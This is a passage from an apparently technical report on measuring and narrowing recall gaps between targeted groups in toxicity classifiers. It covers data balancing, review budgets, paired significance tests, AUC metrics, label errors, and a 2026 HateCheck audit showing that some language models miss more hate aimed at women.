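The prevalence imbalance in toxicity data may also be the reverse of the one in the theorem. In Civil Comments, comments that refer to homosexual people are toxic more often than comments that refer to men. Equalizing prevalence would mean adding harmless comments about homosexual people or toxic ones about men, and neither is designed to raise the minority's recall. The formula for adding toxic minority posts still holds for such data, but the guarantee that equal prevalence will narrow the gap does not.

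The remedy for group-size imbalance is to add toxic and harmless posts about the minority in their existing proportions. This raises the log-odds only where a post about the minority is more likely to be toxic than a post about the majority with the same features. Where it is less likely, the log-odds fall, and recall can fall too. Ma and colleagues therefore also assume that the log-odds rise by some minimum amount just below the boundary. Under this and the other conditions, the gap caused by group size grows at least in proportion to how far the majority's share of the data exceeds one half.

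Full balancing goes further and brings all four cells up to the size of the largest. This evens out the groups and also makes half of the training data toxic. Equalizing the labels multiplies every post's predicted odds of being toxic by the same factor. If 8% of posts were toxic before, that factor is 11.5, so a post that the classifier used to give an 8% chance of being toxic now gets 50%. For both groups, equalizing the labels has exactly the same effect as using a much lower shared threshold.

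These results describe the best possible classifier for a given mix of data. For a trained classifier, Ma and colleagues add error terms that shrink as the training set grows. They also add a term that does not shrink with more data, for the error that arises when a model is too simple to fit the true probabilities.

In practice, added data can help some groups and hurt others. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. For one hospital, every added source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but lowered it almost every time for patients in the "Other" category. Raising a group's share of the training data had no statistically significant relationship with its accuracy. These results are consistent with the theorem, because Tan and colleagues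 measured accuracy instead of recall and added patients with both outcomes from hospitals whose patients differed. Developers who gather extra toxic posts from another platform are in a similar position, so they can't count on every group's recall rising.

### When the added posts are synthetic

Developers often lack real posts to add, so they generate synthetic ones. Ma and colleagues measure a generator's error by its total variation distance from the real cell, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event. They weight each cell's error by how much synthetic data the cell needs. With full balancing, the guaranteed reduction in the gap falls by a constant times the square root of this weighted error. Cutting the weighted error to a quarter therefore only halves this loss.

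The cell that needs the most synthetic posts also has the fewest real posts for a generator to learn from. Surana's test set, for example, had fewer than 50 toxic comments that mentioned Black people. A generator trained only on so few comments can produce thousands more, but they add no new information about how people abuse Black people. A generator pretrained on other text could add some.

Even a perfect generator would not necessarily close the gap. Ma and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows and the generator's error vanishes, the gap approaches that of an ideal classifier trained on perfectly balanced data. That gap can be well above zero, because balancing changes how many posts each cell has but not what the posts are like. If abuse of the minority is more often coded or ironic, it remains harder to recognize.

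The proposed adaptive method, Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation, therefore searches for a better mix than equal cells. It starts with no synthetic data and tries adding some to each cell in turn. It tests every candidate on real data held out from training and rejects those that lower accuracy by more than a set tolerance. Of the rest, it keeps the one with the smallest gap if the improvement is large enough. Later steps can also remove synthetic data. When no single change helps, the method searches nearby combinations, and it stops if that fails too.

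### What the experiments found

Ma and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 15 numerical features. The training set had 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative examples for group A, and 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative examples for group B. They trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, and averaged the results over 200 runs. Without balancing, the gap was 28.0 points.

| How they added weight to a cell | Gap with full balancing | Gap with the adaptive method |
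|---|---|---|
| Reweighting: count existing examples more heavily | 23.6 points | 16.7 points |
| SMOTE: blend neighbouring examples | 21.4 points | 14.5 points |
| ADASYN: like SMOTE, but with more blends in difficult areas | 20.6 points | 15.3 points |

Full balancing removed at most about a quarter of the gap, and the adaptive method removed about half. Every method raised accuracy on a test set with equal cells from 61.9% to between 73% and 76%, so in this simulation a smaller gap did not require a less accurate classifier. The adaptive method's accuracy was less than one point below that of full balancing.

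These numbers don't show how each group fared, because the results table lists the gap, accuracy and two ranking measures but neither group's recall. The adaptive method minimizes the size of the gap and limits only how much accuracy is lost, so it could choose a mix that lowers the majority's recall. The theorem that neither group loses applies only to additions to B+, but the method may add to any cell.

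Another simulation shows that the gap alone can be misleading. Ma and colleagues kept 3,000 examples in each group and cut the number of positive examples in group B from 1,500 to 30. Without balancing, the gap first grew, as the theory predicts, but shrank again at the extreme because recall was falling for both groups. Full balancing kept the gap much smaller over most of the range but became unstable when very few positive examples were left.

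Their real data were the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, not posts, and they predicted who would reoffend within two years, with men as group A and women as group B. Over 100 random splits of the data, full balancing reduced the average gap and the adaptive method reduced it further, mostly with its first change. This held for reweighting, SMOTE and a diffusion model, which generates new examples by removing noise step by step.

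The experiments support the practical idea more than they test the theorems. SMOTE creates examples only on the lines between existing ones, and Ma and colleagues point out that it may not satisfy their assumption about generator error. They also did not test on text, where a classifier has far more features and the wording often reveals the group. How much of this applies to toxicity classifiers has to be judged from the results of training methods on toxicity data.

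### A better base model

Most toxicity classifiers are built on a general language model that already represents the meaning of text. A better base model may recognize sarcasm, misspellings or threats more reliably, whichever group they target. The majority's recall can therefore rise as much as the minority's, or more.

In the score model, a better base model can raise recall for both groups, but whether the gap between them narrows or widens depends on the threshold. Suppose a new base model raises the mean score of toxic posts by 0.5 for both groups and leaves the scores of harmless posts unchanged. This raises recall as much as lowering the threshold by 0.5 would, without increasing false positives. At a threshold of 1.5, recall rises from 69.1% to 84.1% for the majority and from 30.9% to 50.0% for the minority, so the gap narrows from 38 to 34 points. At a threshold of 2.5, recall rises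 from 30.9% to 50.0% for the majority and from 6.7% to 15.9% for the minority, so the gap widens from 24 to 34 points.

The new model would narrow the gap more if it improved on something specific to the minority, such as slurs that the old one missed. If the minority's mean rose from 1 to 2 while the majority's rose to 2.5, the gap at a threshold of 1.5 would be 15 percentage points.

Lotfinia and colleagues offer some evidence that a better base model won't by itself remove differences at a shared threshold. They repeated their analysis with 299 more chest X-ray models. For most of these, they pretrained the image encoder, the part that turns an image into features, in several ways, including on racially balanced data. The rest used an untrained encoder. Within each hospital, they again found significant race differences in false positive rates but not in ranking. That makes the threshold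 a more likely source of those differences than the quality of the features. The finding concerns false positives in medical images, so it is only suggestive for recall on toxic text.

### When human reviewers are the limit

So far both groups could gain because the classifier was free to flag more posts. Often the number of flags is limited because people have to check them. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook combines machine learning with manual review by thousands of people. In the queues that *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes, a reviewer who becomes free gets the post with the highest review value, which depends on its predicted severity, predicted views and review time.

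*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) gives a formula for the daily budget:

posts reviewed per day = (moderators × posts per hour × hours per day) / reviewers per post

If 50 moderators each review 60 posts an hour for eight hours a day, and every post gets two reviewers, the budget is 12,000 posts a day. If users write five million posts a day, reviewers see the top 0.24% of the ranking. The budget therefore sets the threshold, and any post that enters the top 0.24% pushes another one out.

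In the score model, a classifier ranks 1,000 toxic posts about the majority, 100 toxic posts about the minority and 9,900 harmless posts by score alone. A threshold of 1.5 sends about 1,384 posts to review. To see which group can lose recall, we keep that number fixed and improve the classifier for one group at a time, by raising the mean score of its toxic posts by one point.

| | Threshold | Majority recall | Minority recall | Recall gap |
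|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.50 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 38 points |
| Better at finding abuse of the minority | 1.52 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0 points |
| Better at finding abuse of the majority | 1.69 | 90.5% | 24.6% | 66 points |

When the classifier improves for the minority, the majority's recall falls by less than one point, because the newly found posts are few and mostly displace harmless ones. Improving it for the majority moves hundreds of posts up the queue and lowers the minority's recall by more than six points, even though the scores of the minority's posts do not change. A small group can therefore lose much more from improvements for a large group than the reverse. If posts about the minority also get fewer views, a ranking that counts views places them even lower.

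*OxonFair* (2024), which presents a toolkit for making classifiers fairer, points out that maximizing worst-group recall under a hard cap on selections leads to equal recall. If each group can have its own threshold, the operator can keep moving review places from groups with higher recall to the worst-served group until recall is equal. Without a cap, the operator could raise the worst group's recall without taking review places from the others.

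Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, adjusted recall across groups in four projects with a fixed number of places, covering mental health outreach, housing inspections, school dropouts and school crowdfunding. The share of places that went to true cases changed by no more than one percentage point, so the total number of true cases reached hardly changed. Almost every extra true case reached in one group therefore replaced one in another.

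The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office wanted to prepare social service plans for the 150 people most likely to face a new case or jail booking. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, found that simply selecting the 150 people with the highest predicted risk under-represented Hispanic people. Equalizing recall within the 150 places added many more Hispanic people but reduced the number of Black people. The share of selected people who did have a new case or booking fell from 72.7% (109 people) to 70.7% (106 people). The office would have needed 218 places to raise the other groups to the best-served group's recall without dropping anyone from the original list.

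## How can an evaluator tell whether the gap has narrowed?

The gap narrows by the minority's gain in recall minus the majority's, so the evaluator has to test that difference directly. A significant rise in the minority's recall is not evidence of a narrower gap, because the majority's recall often rises too.

Suppose an evaluator runs an old and a new classifier on the same posts. A toxic post is "newly caught" if only the new classifier flags it, and "newly missed" if only the old one does.

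| | Toxic posts | Newly caught | Newly missed | Gain in recall | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 200 | 30 | 10 | 10 points | 3.1 points | 4 to 16 points |
| Majority group | 2,000 | 240 | 80 | 8 points | 0.9 points | 6 to 10 points |
| Minority's gain minus majority's | – | – | – | 2 points | 3.2 points | −4 to +8 points |

The standard error is roughly how far an estimate would typically move if the evaluator drew a fresh sample of posts. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With b posts newly caught, c newly missed and n toxic posts in the group,

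gain = (b − c) / n

standard error of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The standard error of the minority's gain is √(40 − 2) / 200, or 3.1 points. The gain of 10 points is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Combining the two groups' standard errors gives √(3.1² + 0.9²), or 3.2 points, for the difference between their gains. The gap narrowed by 2 points in this sample, but the data are compatible with anything from a widening of 4 points to a narrowing of 8.

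The evaluator has to test the difference between the two groups' gains, not just whether each gain is significant. Suppose each group had 200 toxic posts, and recall rose by 10 points for the minority and 5 for the majority, with a standard error of 3.1 points on each gain. The minority's gain would be significant and the majority's would not. But the 5-point difference between the gains would have a standard error of 4.4 points, so there would be no good evidence that the gap had narrowed.

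An interval for the change in the gap that includes zero does not show that the gap stayed the same. To claim that it did, an evaluator should decide in advance how small a change would be negligible, say 2 points either way, and check that the whole interval lies inside those limits. An interval from −4 to +8 points is too wide to show either that the gap changed or that it stayed the same.

### How many toxic posts does the test need?

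The standard error of a single recall estimate R is

√(R × (1 − R) / n)

where n is again the number of toxic posts about the group. Harmless posts don't help, however many there are. With a recall of 60% on 200 toxic posts, the standard error is 3.5 points. With a recall of 80% on 2,000, it is 0.9 points.

The smallest group limits the test because it contributes most of the standard error. In the example, an unlimited supply of posts about the majority would reduce the standard error of the narrowing only from 3.2 to 3.1 points. Halving the standard error would take four times as many posts about both groups. An evaluator would need about 2,000 toxic posts about the minority and 20,000 about the majority for an estimated narrowing of 2 points to be significant. Even then, a true narrowing of 2 points would produce a significant result only about half the time. Doubling both numbers would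 raise that to about 80%. At the rate in Surana's test set, the evaluator would have to collect more than 800,000 news comments to find 2,000 toxic ones that mention Black people.

Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) did a similar calculation for a single classifier in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* In their simulation, the smaller group makes up 20% of the data, 20% of each group's examples are positive, and the groups' recalls are 95% and 90%. To have a 95% chance of measuring this 5-point gap to within one point, an evaluator needs at least 96,000 labelled examples, of which about 3,800 would be positives from the smaller group. Ji and colleagues also drew 1,000 random samples of 50, 100 and 200 labelled examples from each of several real data sets. The estimated gap was often two or three times the true one, and in many samples it had the wrong sign.

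Test sets in natural language processing can be too small to confirm a gap between groups. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, considers a system that identifies whom a pronoun refers to and is 5% more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that don't. To conclude with 95% confidence that the system is biased, an evaluator would need a test set 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, the largest then available for that purpose.

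Many audits ignore this uncertainty and report a violation whenever a gap exceeds a fixed limit, such as 10 points. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, tried that rule on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, the rule found a violation in about half the splits, while a test that took the group's size into account gave the same result every time. Some groups are too small for any test. If a classifier gives half the population an unfavourable decision, at least nine members of a group of ten must get one for the test to detect a disadvantage.

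Unlabelled posts can help an evaluator estimate the gap. Ji and colleagues use labelled examples to learn how a classifier's scores relate to the true labels in each group, then apply that relationship to unlabelled examples. This reduced the estimation error across several data sets and classifiers. But the method depends on learning the relationship accurately, which may be hard for a group with few labelled posts.

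### The paired bootstrap

The formulas above assume that no post is about both groups, but posts often mention several groups. Baldini and colleagues found that 40% of the comments about men in their Civil Comments test set were also about women. The paired bootstrap accounts for this overlap and also works for measures without a simple formula, such as worst-group recall.

The evaluator draws a new sample from the test posts, with replacement, until it is as large as the original. Some posts will appear more than once and others not at all. The method is paired because each post is drawn together with both classifiers' decisions on it. The evaluator calculates each group's gain on this sample, subtracts one from the other, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the posts come in clusters, such as replies in one thread or one sentence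 repeated with different identities, the evaluator should draw whole clusters instead of single posts.

Pairing each post's old and new decisions gives a narrower interval for the change in the gap, because the two classifiers agree on most posts. Suppose recall rose from 60% to 70% for the minority and from 80% to 88% for the majority, so the gap narrowed by 2 points. The interval for that narrowing would be about −4 to +8 points with paired decisions, but about −8 to +12 if the evaluator treated the old and new results as coming from unrelated samples.

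*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the bootstrap can't make up for a tiny sample. If a classifier catches all ten of the toxic posts about a group, every bootstrap sample will also have a recall of 100%, and the interval will have no width. A Bayesian interval is more sensible here. Ji and colleagues start by treating every recall from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then update on the data. Ten catches out of ten would give an interval from about 72% to just under 100%. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method when any count in the comparison is below 30. For recall, the counts are the toxic posts caught and missed, both in the group and in the rest of the data.

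### Would the result survive retraining?

All these intervals cover uncertainty about the posts for two particular classifiers, so they don't show whether training another classifier with the new method would narrow the gap again. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and some of the starting weights, so a different random seed can produce a classifier with a different gap.

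In 2021, Baldini and colleagues measured how much the gap varies with the random seed. They trained 14 pretrained language models to detect toxicity in Civil Comments and in HateXplain, a smaller collection of posts from Twitter and Gab. Their equalized-odds measure was the larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate. On Civil Comments, changing only the seed moved this measure by up to 5 points. When they compared HateXplain posts that mention religion with posts that don't, it moved by 15 points or more for several models. For DeBERTa-large, it ranged from 11 to 30 points while balanced accuracy (the average of the model's accuracy on toxic and on harmless posts) stayed between 79% and 80%, so accuracy would have been almost no help in choosing the run with the smallest gap.

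The choice of model mattered about as much as the seed did. The best and worst models differed by about 10 points on Civil Comments and 15 on HateXplain. Size explained little of this. Parameter count correlated with the equalized-odds difference at −0.36 on Civil Comments and −0.19 on HateXplain, so larger models were slightly fairer on average. The largest model had 400 million parameters, which is small by current standards, so these figures shouldn't be applied to today's systems. The lesson about seeds still holds for any classifier someone trains.

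A claim about a training method needs several runs of both the old and the new method, because the gap varies with the random seed. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, five runs of each method leave a standard error of 1.9 points in the difference between their average gaps, from the seeds alone. More runs reduce this uncertainty, but they don't replace a larger test set, because every run is scored on the same posts.

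### What ranking metrics can and can't detect

The usual ranking metric is AUC, the same metric as the AUROC in the chest X-ray study. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Borkan and colleagues define three versions of AUC for comparing a group with the rest of the data, which they call the background.

| Metric | Toxic posts come from | Harmless posts come from | A low value warns of |
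|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | Poor ranking within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background | The group | Wrongful flags on posts about the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | The background | Missed abuse of the group |

BNSP AUC is the metric most closely related to missed abuse. It falls when toxic posts about the group score lower than harmless posts about other things. Any threshold low enough to catch those toxic posts would also flag the harmless ones.

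A classifier can rank posts equally well within each group and still have a recall gap at a shared threshold, so subgroup AUC is not enough. In the version of the score model that shows this, subgroup AUC is 92% for both groups. The gap does show up in BNSP AUC, which is only 76% for the minority.

Even BNSP AUC can miss a recall gap of any size. Suppose every harmless post scores below 0.3, every toxic post about the minority scores between 0.65 and 0.75, and every toxic post about the majority scores above 0.85. All three AUCs are 100% for both groups, since every toxic post outscores every harmless one. But at a threshold of 0.8, recall is 100% for the majority and zero for the minority. A threshold of 0.5 would catch every toxic post, but the AUCs are the same whichever threshold the operator uses.

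Borkan and colleagues knew of this weakness and proposed another measure, the Average Equality Gap. For toxic posts, it is the probability that a post about the group scores higher than a post from the background, minus one half. It is zero if the groups have equal recall at every threshold. But a value of zero guarantees equal recall at only one threshold between the extremes, which may not be the one in use. In one of their simulations, the group's scores have the same average as the background's but are more spread out, and none of the metrics shows a substantial difference.

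An evaluator can still use the metrics to find out what kind of error a change has fixed. Borkan and colleagues compared two early versions of Perspective on 77,000 template sentences. For sentences with the word "homosexual", BPSN AUC rose from 43% to 91%, while BNSP AUC was 100% both times. The update made wrongful flags much less likely, and there was no missed abuse in these simple sentences for BNSP AUC to detect.

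A group's AUC may also rise because the classifier got better for everyone. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) compared several ways of training on Civil Comments with a few human labels and many machine-generated ones. Subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC, averaged over 13 identities, ranked the methods in the same order as overall AUC. The Average Equality Gap for harmless comments was best for a different method, though only slightly. A random classifier would get a perfect score on that gap, so the gap can't replace a measure of accuracy.

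### When the labels miss abuse

If the raters and the classifier both overlook some of the abuse aimed at the minority, the minority's measured recall is too high and the gap may look too small.

Such labelling errors can also hide an improvement. In the earlier example, members of the minority would label 20 more posts toxic, none of which the classifier flags. The errors would hide the improvement if a new version flagged ten of those 20 and otherwise made the same decisions.

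| | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 60% | 60% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Group members' labels | 50% | 58% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

Scored against the original labels, the new version has no higher recall for the minority and wrongly flags more posts, but scored against group members' labels, its recall is 8 points higher with no increase in wrongly flagged posts. A larger test set with the original kind of labels would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

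Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics assume reliable labels, and Baldini and colleagues checked labels in their data by hand and disagreed with some of them. Unreliable labels are a worse problem when one classifier supplies the labels for another. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have used Perspective's scores to label training data and then judged the resulting models against Perspective. A model that has learned Perspective's errors does well on such a test.

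To check for this, an evaluator can ask members of the targeted group to relabel a random sample of posts. The sample has to include posts that the original raters called harmless and neither classifier flagged, because the overlooked abuse would be among them. If the gap narrows under one set of labels but not the other, the evaluator should report both results.

### When one group's posts are harder

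A test set can also contain harder posts for one group than for another. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of explicit abuse and 40% of implicit abuse, such as sarcasm and coded insults, regardless of which group the abuse targets. Suppose also that 80% of the toxic posts about the majority are explicit, compared with 40% of those about the minority. Recall is then 80% for the majority and 60% for the minority, and the 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of posts.

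Whether that matters depends on where the mix came from. If people really do attack the minority more subtly, the gap fairly measures how much less protection its members get. The gap exaggerates that difference if whoever built the test set went looking for subtle examples about the minority. Either way, a new classifier that catches 50% of implicit abuse instead of 40% would raise recall by 2 points for the majority and 6 for the minority, narrowing the gap by 4 points without any change specific to the minority.

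The length of the test comments also affects the result. When Borkan and colleagues compared the two versions of Perspective on real comments, the newer one did better for most identities on comments under 100 characters, but results changed much less across comments of all lengths. A test set of short comments would have made the update look more successful than it was. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues add that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it could not catch abuse that came later. A group whose abusers write longer texts would have had lower recall for that reason alone.

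Evaluators can separate these effects by reporting recall for each type of post, reweighting both groups' posts to the same mix, or using template sentences that differ only in the identity mentioned. Reweighted recall shows whether the classifier catches similar abuse of the two groups at similar rates, while unweighted recall shows how much of the abuse in the sample it catches. An evaluator comparing two classifiers should at least use the same test posts for both, because a new test set can change the gap by itself.

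### Auditing with fewer queries

Outside auditors often have to pay for each post they submit to a commercial classifier, or face a limit on how many they can submit. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses posts adaptively, so that auditors need fewer of them to estimate the difference in subgroup AUC between two groups.

The auditor first submits a small sample of posts balanced by group and label, then trains two stand-in models to imitate the scores received so far. One makes the AUC difference as large as those scores allow, and the other makes it as small. The true difference should lie between the two. Next, the auditor submits the posts on which the stand-ins disagree most, retrains the stand-ins on the new scores, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

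On Civil Comments, this method needed an average of 144 queries to bring the error below 0.02, while ordinary stratified sampling needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. To bring the error below 0.05, the method needed 80 queries instead of 452. In a second test, on job predictions from GPT-4.1-mini, it needed 340 queries instead of 1,748 to bring the error below 0.02.

The largest reduction in queries came in an easy case, because Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues had deliberately flipped training labels to give the Civil Comments classifier a large AUC difference of about 0.14. The method also reduces only the number of queries. The auditor still needs toxicity and group labels for the whole pool of about 50,000 comments, and such labels are usually lacking for small groups. The researchers suggest that the approach could extend to recall gaps at a fixed threshold but do not test this. To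 measure a change, an auditor would have to audit both versions of the classifier, and two errors of 0.02 could add up to 0.04.

### After Perspective closes

A paired test needs both classifiers' decisions on the same posts. Perspective will stop providing scores after 31 December 2026, so a site that replaces it in January 2027 won't be able to run this test on new posts to check whether the replacement has a smaller recall gap.

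Saved scores will partly replace access to Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. The release contains only identifiers and scores, but where the original texts are still available, an evaluator can run a new classifier on them and compare the two classifiers at any threshold. Evaluators won't be able to use Perspective to score newly collected abuse or to check how its score for a sentence would change if the sentence named a different identity.

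Measurements were hard to repeat even while the service was running, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users fixed versions. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite an earlier study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. An evaluator who measured a recall gap before and after such an update could easily have mistaken the update's effect for that of their own intervention.

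Other hosted services carry the same risk. For instance, the model behind the "latest" label in OpenAI's moderation endpoint may change. Evaluators can protect themselves by saving every score with its date and model version, or by using a model with downloadable weights, which they can run again years later.

### What an evaluation should print

Many studies of hate speech detection report too little for any of these checks. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarizes a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 (35.7%) fully reported a fairness or bias analysis, although those published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. Only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate, so most would also have had trouble separating a recall gap from a difference in the mix of posts.

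The table below lists the numbers an evaluator needs. It completes the example from the start of the section, with starting recalls of 80% and 60% and invented results for harmless posts.

| | Posts | Old | New | Newly flagged | No longer flagged | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority recall | 2,000 toxic | 80% | 88% | 240 | 80 | +8.0 points (6.3 to 9.7) |
| Minority recall | 200 toxic | 60% | 70% | 30 | 10 | +10.0 points (4.0 to 16.0) |
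| Recall gap | – | 20 points | 18 points | – | – | Narrowed by 2.0 points (−4.3 to 8.3) |
| Majority false positive rate | 18,000 harmless | 5% | 6% | 270 | 90 | +1.0 point (0.8 to 1.2) |
| Minority false positive rate | 1,800 harmless | 10% | 12% | 54 | 18 | +2.0 points (1.1 to 2.9) |

With more than two groups, each needs its own rows. The evaluation should also give the threshold for each classifier, the model versions and test dates, and who labelled the posts. If it makes a claim about a training method, it should give the number of runs and how much the gap varied between them. Papers are most likely to leave out the two columns of changed decisions, but a reader can't calculate the paired intervals from the recalls alone.

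## How large are the gaps in present systems, and which groups do they affect?

Some current language models have almost no recall gap when only the name of the targeted group changes, but one misses about eight more of every hundred hateful statements about women than about other groups. Wang and Song found this in September 2026 by running the HateCheck test cases through DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, so the gap was not visible in their overall scores.

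### The same sentence about a different group

HateCheck has 421 templates with an identical version for each of its seven groups. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. Let e(t, g) be 1 if a model misjudges template t when it names group g, and 0 if the model gets it right. As a formula, Wang and Song's comparison of each group with the other six, which they call excess error, is

Δ(g) = average over all templates t of [e(t, g) − (sum of e(t, h) over the six other groups h) / 6]

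This gives the excess miss rate on hateful templates and the excess false positive rate on harmless ones. A template that a model misses for every group adds nothing to any group's sum, so difficult wording doesn't count against any group. A template that it misses only for women adds 1 to the sum for women and subtracts 1/6 from the sum for each other group. The seven excess errors therefore always add to zero.

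| Model | Excess miss rate, women (95% interval) | Excess miss rate, immigrants (95% interval) | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | +8.3 points (5.4 to 11.2) | +2.9 points (1.0 to 5.1) | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek | +4.4 points (2.3 to 6.6) | +0.8 points (−0.6 to 2.3) | 6.2% |
| GLM | +1.6 points (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 points (−1.0 to 0.7) | 2.2% |
| MiniMax | +0.6 points (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 points (−0.4 to 0.0) | 0.9% |

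For the other five groups, every model's interval included zero. Hy4's figure for immigrants understates how far its recall for them falls below its recall for those five groups, because the comparison group includes women, for whom Hy4's recall was even lower.

Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women. If all of them came from the shared templates, its recall was about 90% for women and 98% on average for the other groups, and it missed hateful statements about women more than six times as often as those about the other groups. The 32 statements are only 1.4% of the 2,275 hateful statements that the shared templates produce, so catching them all would have raised Hy4's balanced accuracy by less than one point.

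Most of these statements were not subtle. Eight expressed open dislike, four used profanity and nine had altered spelling. When Hy4 missed a plain statement, it tended to miss the misspelled versions too, which suggests a systematic weakness. These linked errors also make the intervals in the table somewhat too narrow, because Wang and Song resampled templates as if errors on related sentences were independent. With wider intervals, the small gap for GLM may not be distinguishable from zero.

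### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song prompted each model for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, then compared its reasons across versions of the same template. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but described the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but caught for other groups, and in 9 of the 16 such templates for DeepSeek.

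Hy4's stated reason was more often political when the text was about immigrants. For example, it treated a claim that letting more immigrants into government would ruin the country as legitimate comment on immigration policy.

These reasons don't prove what caused the errors. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so a model may have generated the reason to fit a label it had already given. Wang and Song also found the contrasts by searching for set phrases, such as "personal dislike" or "an individual", which can misclassify a sentence. They treat the reasons as the models' stated criteria and make no claim about how the models computed the labels.

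Some of the verdicts are also defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" suggests that the speaker cares about the person's identity. DeepSeek identified violent intent in a threat to murder "that woman", but no sign that her sex was the motive. HateCheck labels the threat hateful, and an evaluator who disagreed would count fewer misses for women. But this doesn't explain every case, since Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

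One possible remedy is to define hate speech in the prompt. Wang and Song did this with HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics. The excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but barely changed for GLM. Neither fall was statistically significant. The interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition may have done nothing or removed most of the gap. The remaining excess was clearly above zero for both Hy4 and DeepSeek.

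The definition widened the gap for one group, immigrants. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. Hy4 missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught before, and its explanations cited their absence from the definition. The excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, a significant change. Anyone who adds a list of protected groups to a prompt should therefore check recall for the groups it leaves out.

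Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers would not have closed the gap either. The models' average confidence in their wrong answers did not differ systematically between groups, so reviewers who saw only low-confidence verdicts would have been no more likely to catch missed abuse of women than missed abuse of other groups.

### Most differences in wrongful flags came from the test

GLM also produced more false positives for Black people, flagging 10.4% of the harmless statements about them and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But this comparison includes 132 HateCheck templates that exist only for some groups, many of which contain reclaimed slurs. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people came from these templates. On the shared templates, the excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

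Wang and Song found the same pattern across models. Most differences in false positives shrank towards zero once the wording was the same, but the differences in misses for women did not. False positives on reclaimed slurs are still a problem for the people who use them, but they don't show that GLM treats the same harmless sentence very differently when it names another group.

### Has the gap for women narrowed since 2021?

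The gap for women also appeared in earlier classifiers. In the original HateCheck results, as reported by Wang and Song, BERT classifiers trained on hate speech data made errors about twice as often on cases about women as on cases about other groups. Wang and Song also cite a later evaluation in which GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. *Lost in Moderation*, by Hartmann and colleagues, reports that the early classifiers were also biased with respect to disabled people and immigrants, but that Röttger and colleagues found no systematic bias against any group in Perspective.

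The best models of 2026 score far higher on HateCheck than the BERT classifiers did, but a gap for women remained in some models. Nobody has followed one system over time. The early classifiers were trained on particular collections of labelled posts, while the 2026 models are general-purpose and were given a prompt. The older comparison also counts errors on harmless cases, so it can't be compared directly with Hy4's sixfold difference in miss rates. HateCheck has also been public for years, so its sentences may be in the newer models' training data.

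The gap is avoidable on these templates, since MiniMax had almost none in 2026. Its overall score, however, was the lowest of the four models. All four come from Chinese developers, so it is an open question whether the strongest American models have a gap.

### Five commercial moderation services

Many sites use a dedicated moderation service instead of a general-purpose model. Hartmann and colleagues audited five of these services with about five million queries between March and August 2024, so the results describe older versions. They used four datasets. Much of the hate in ToxiGen, which is partly machine-generated, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) is implicit, expressed through irony or coded language, for example. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit.

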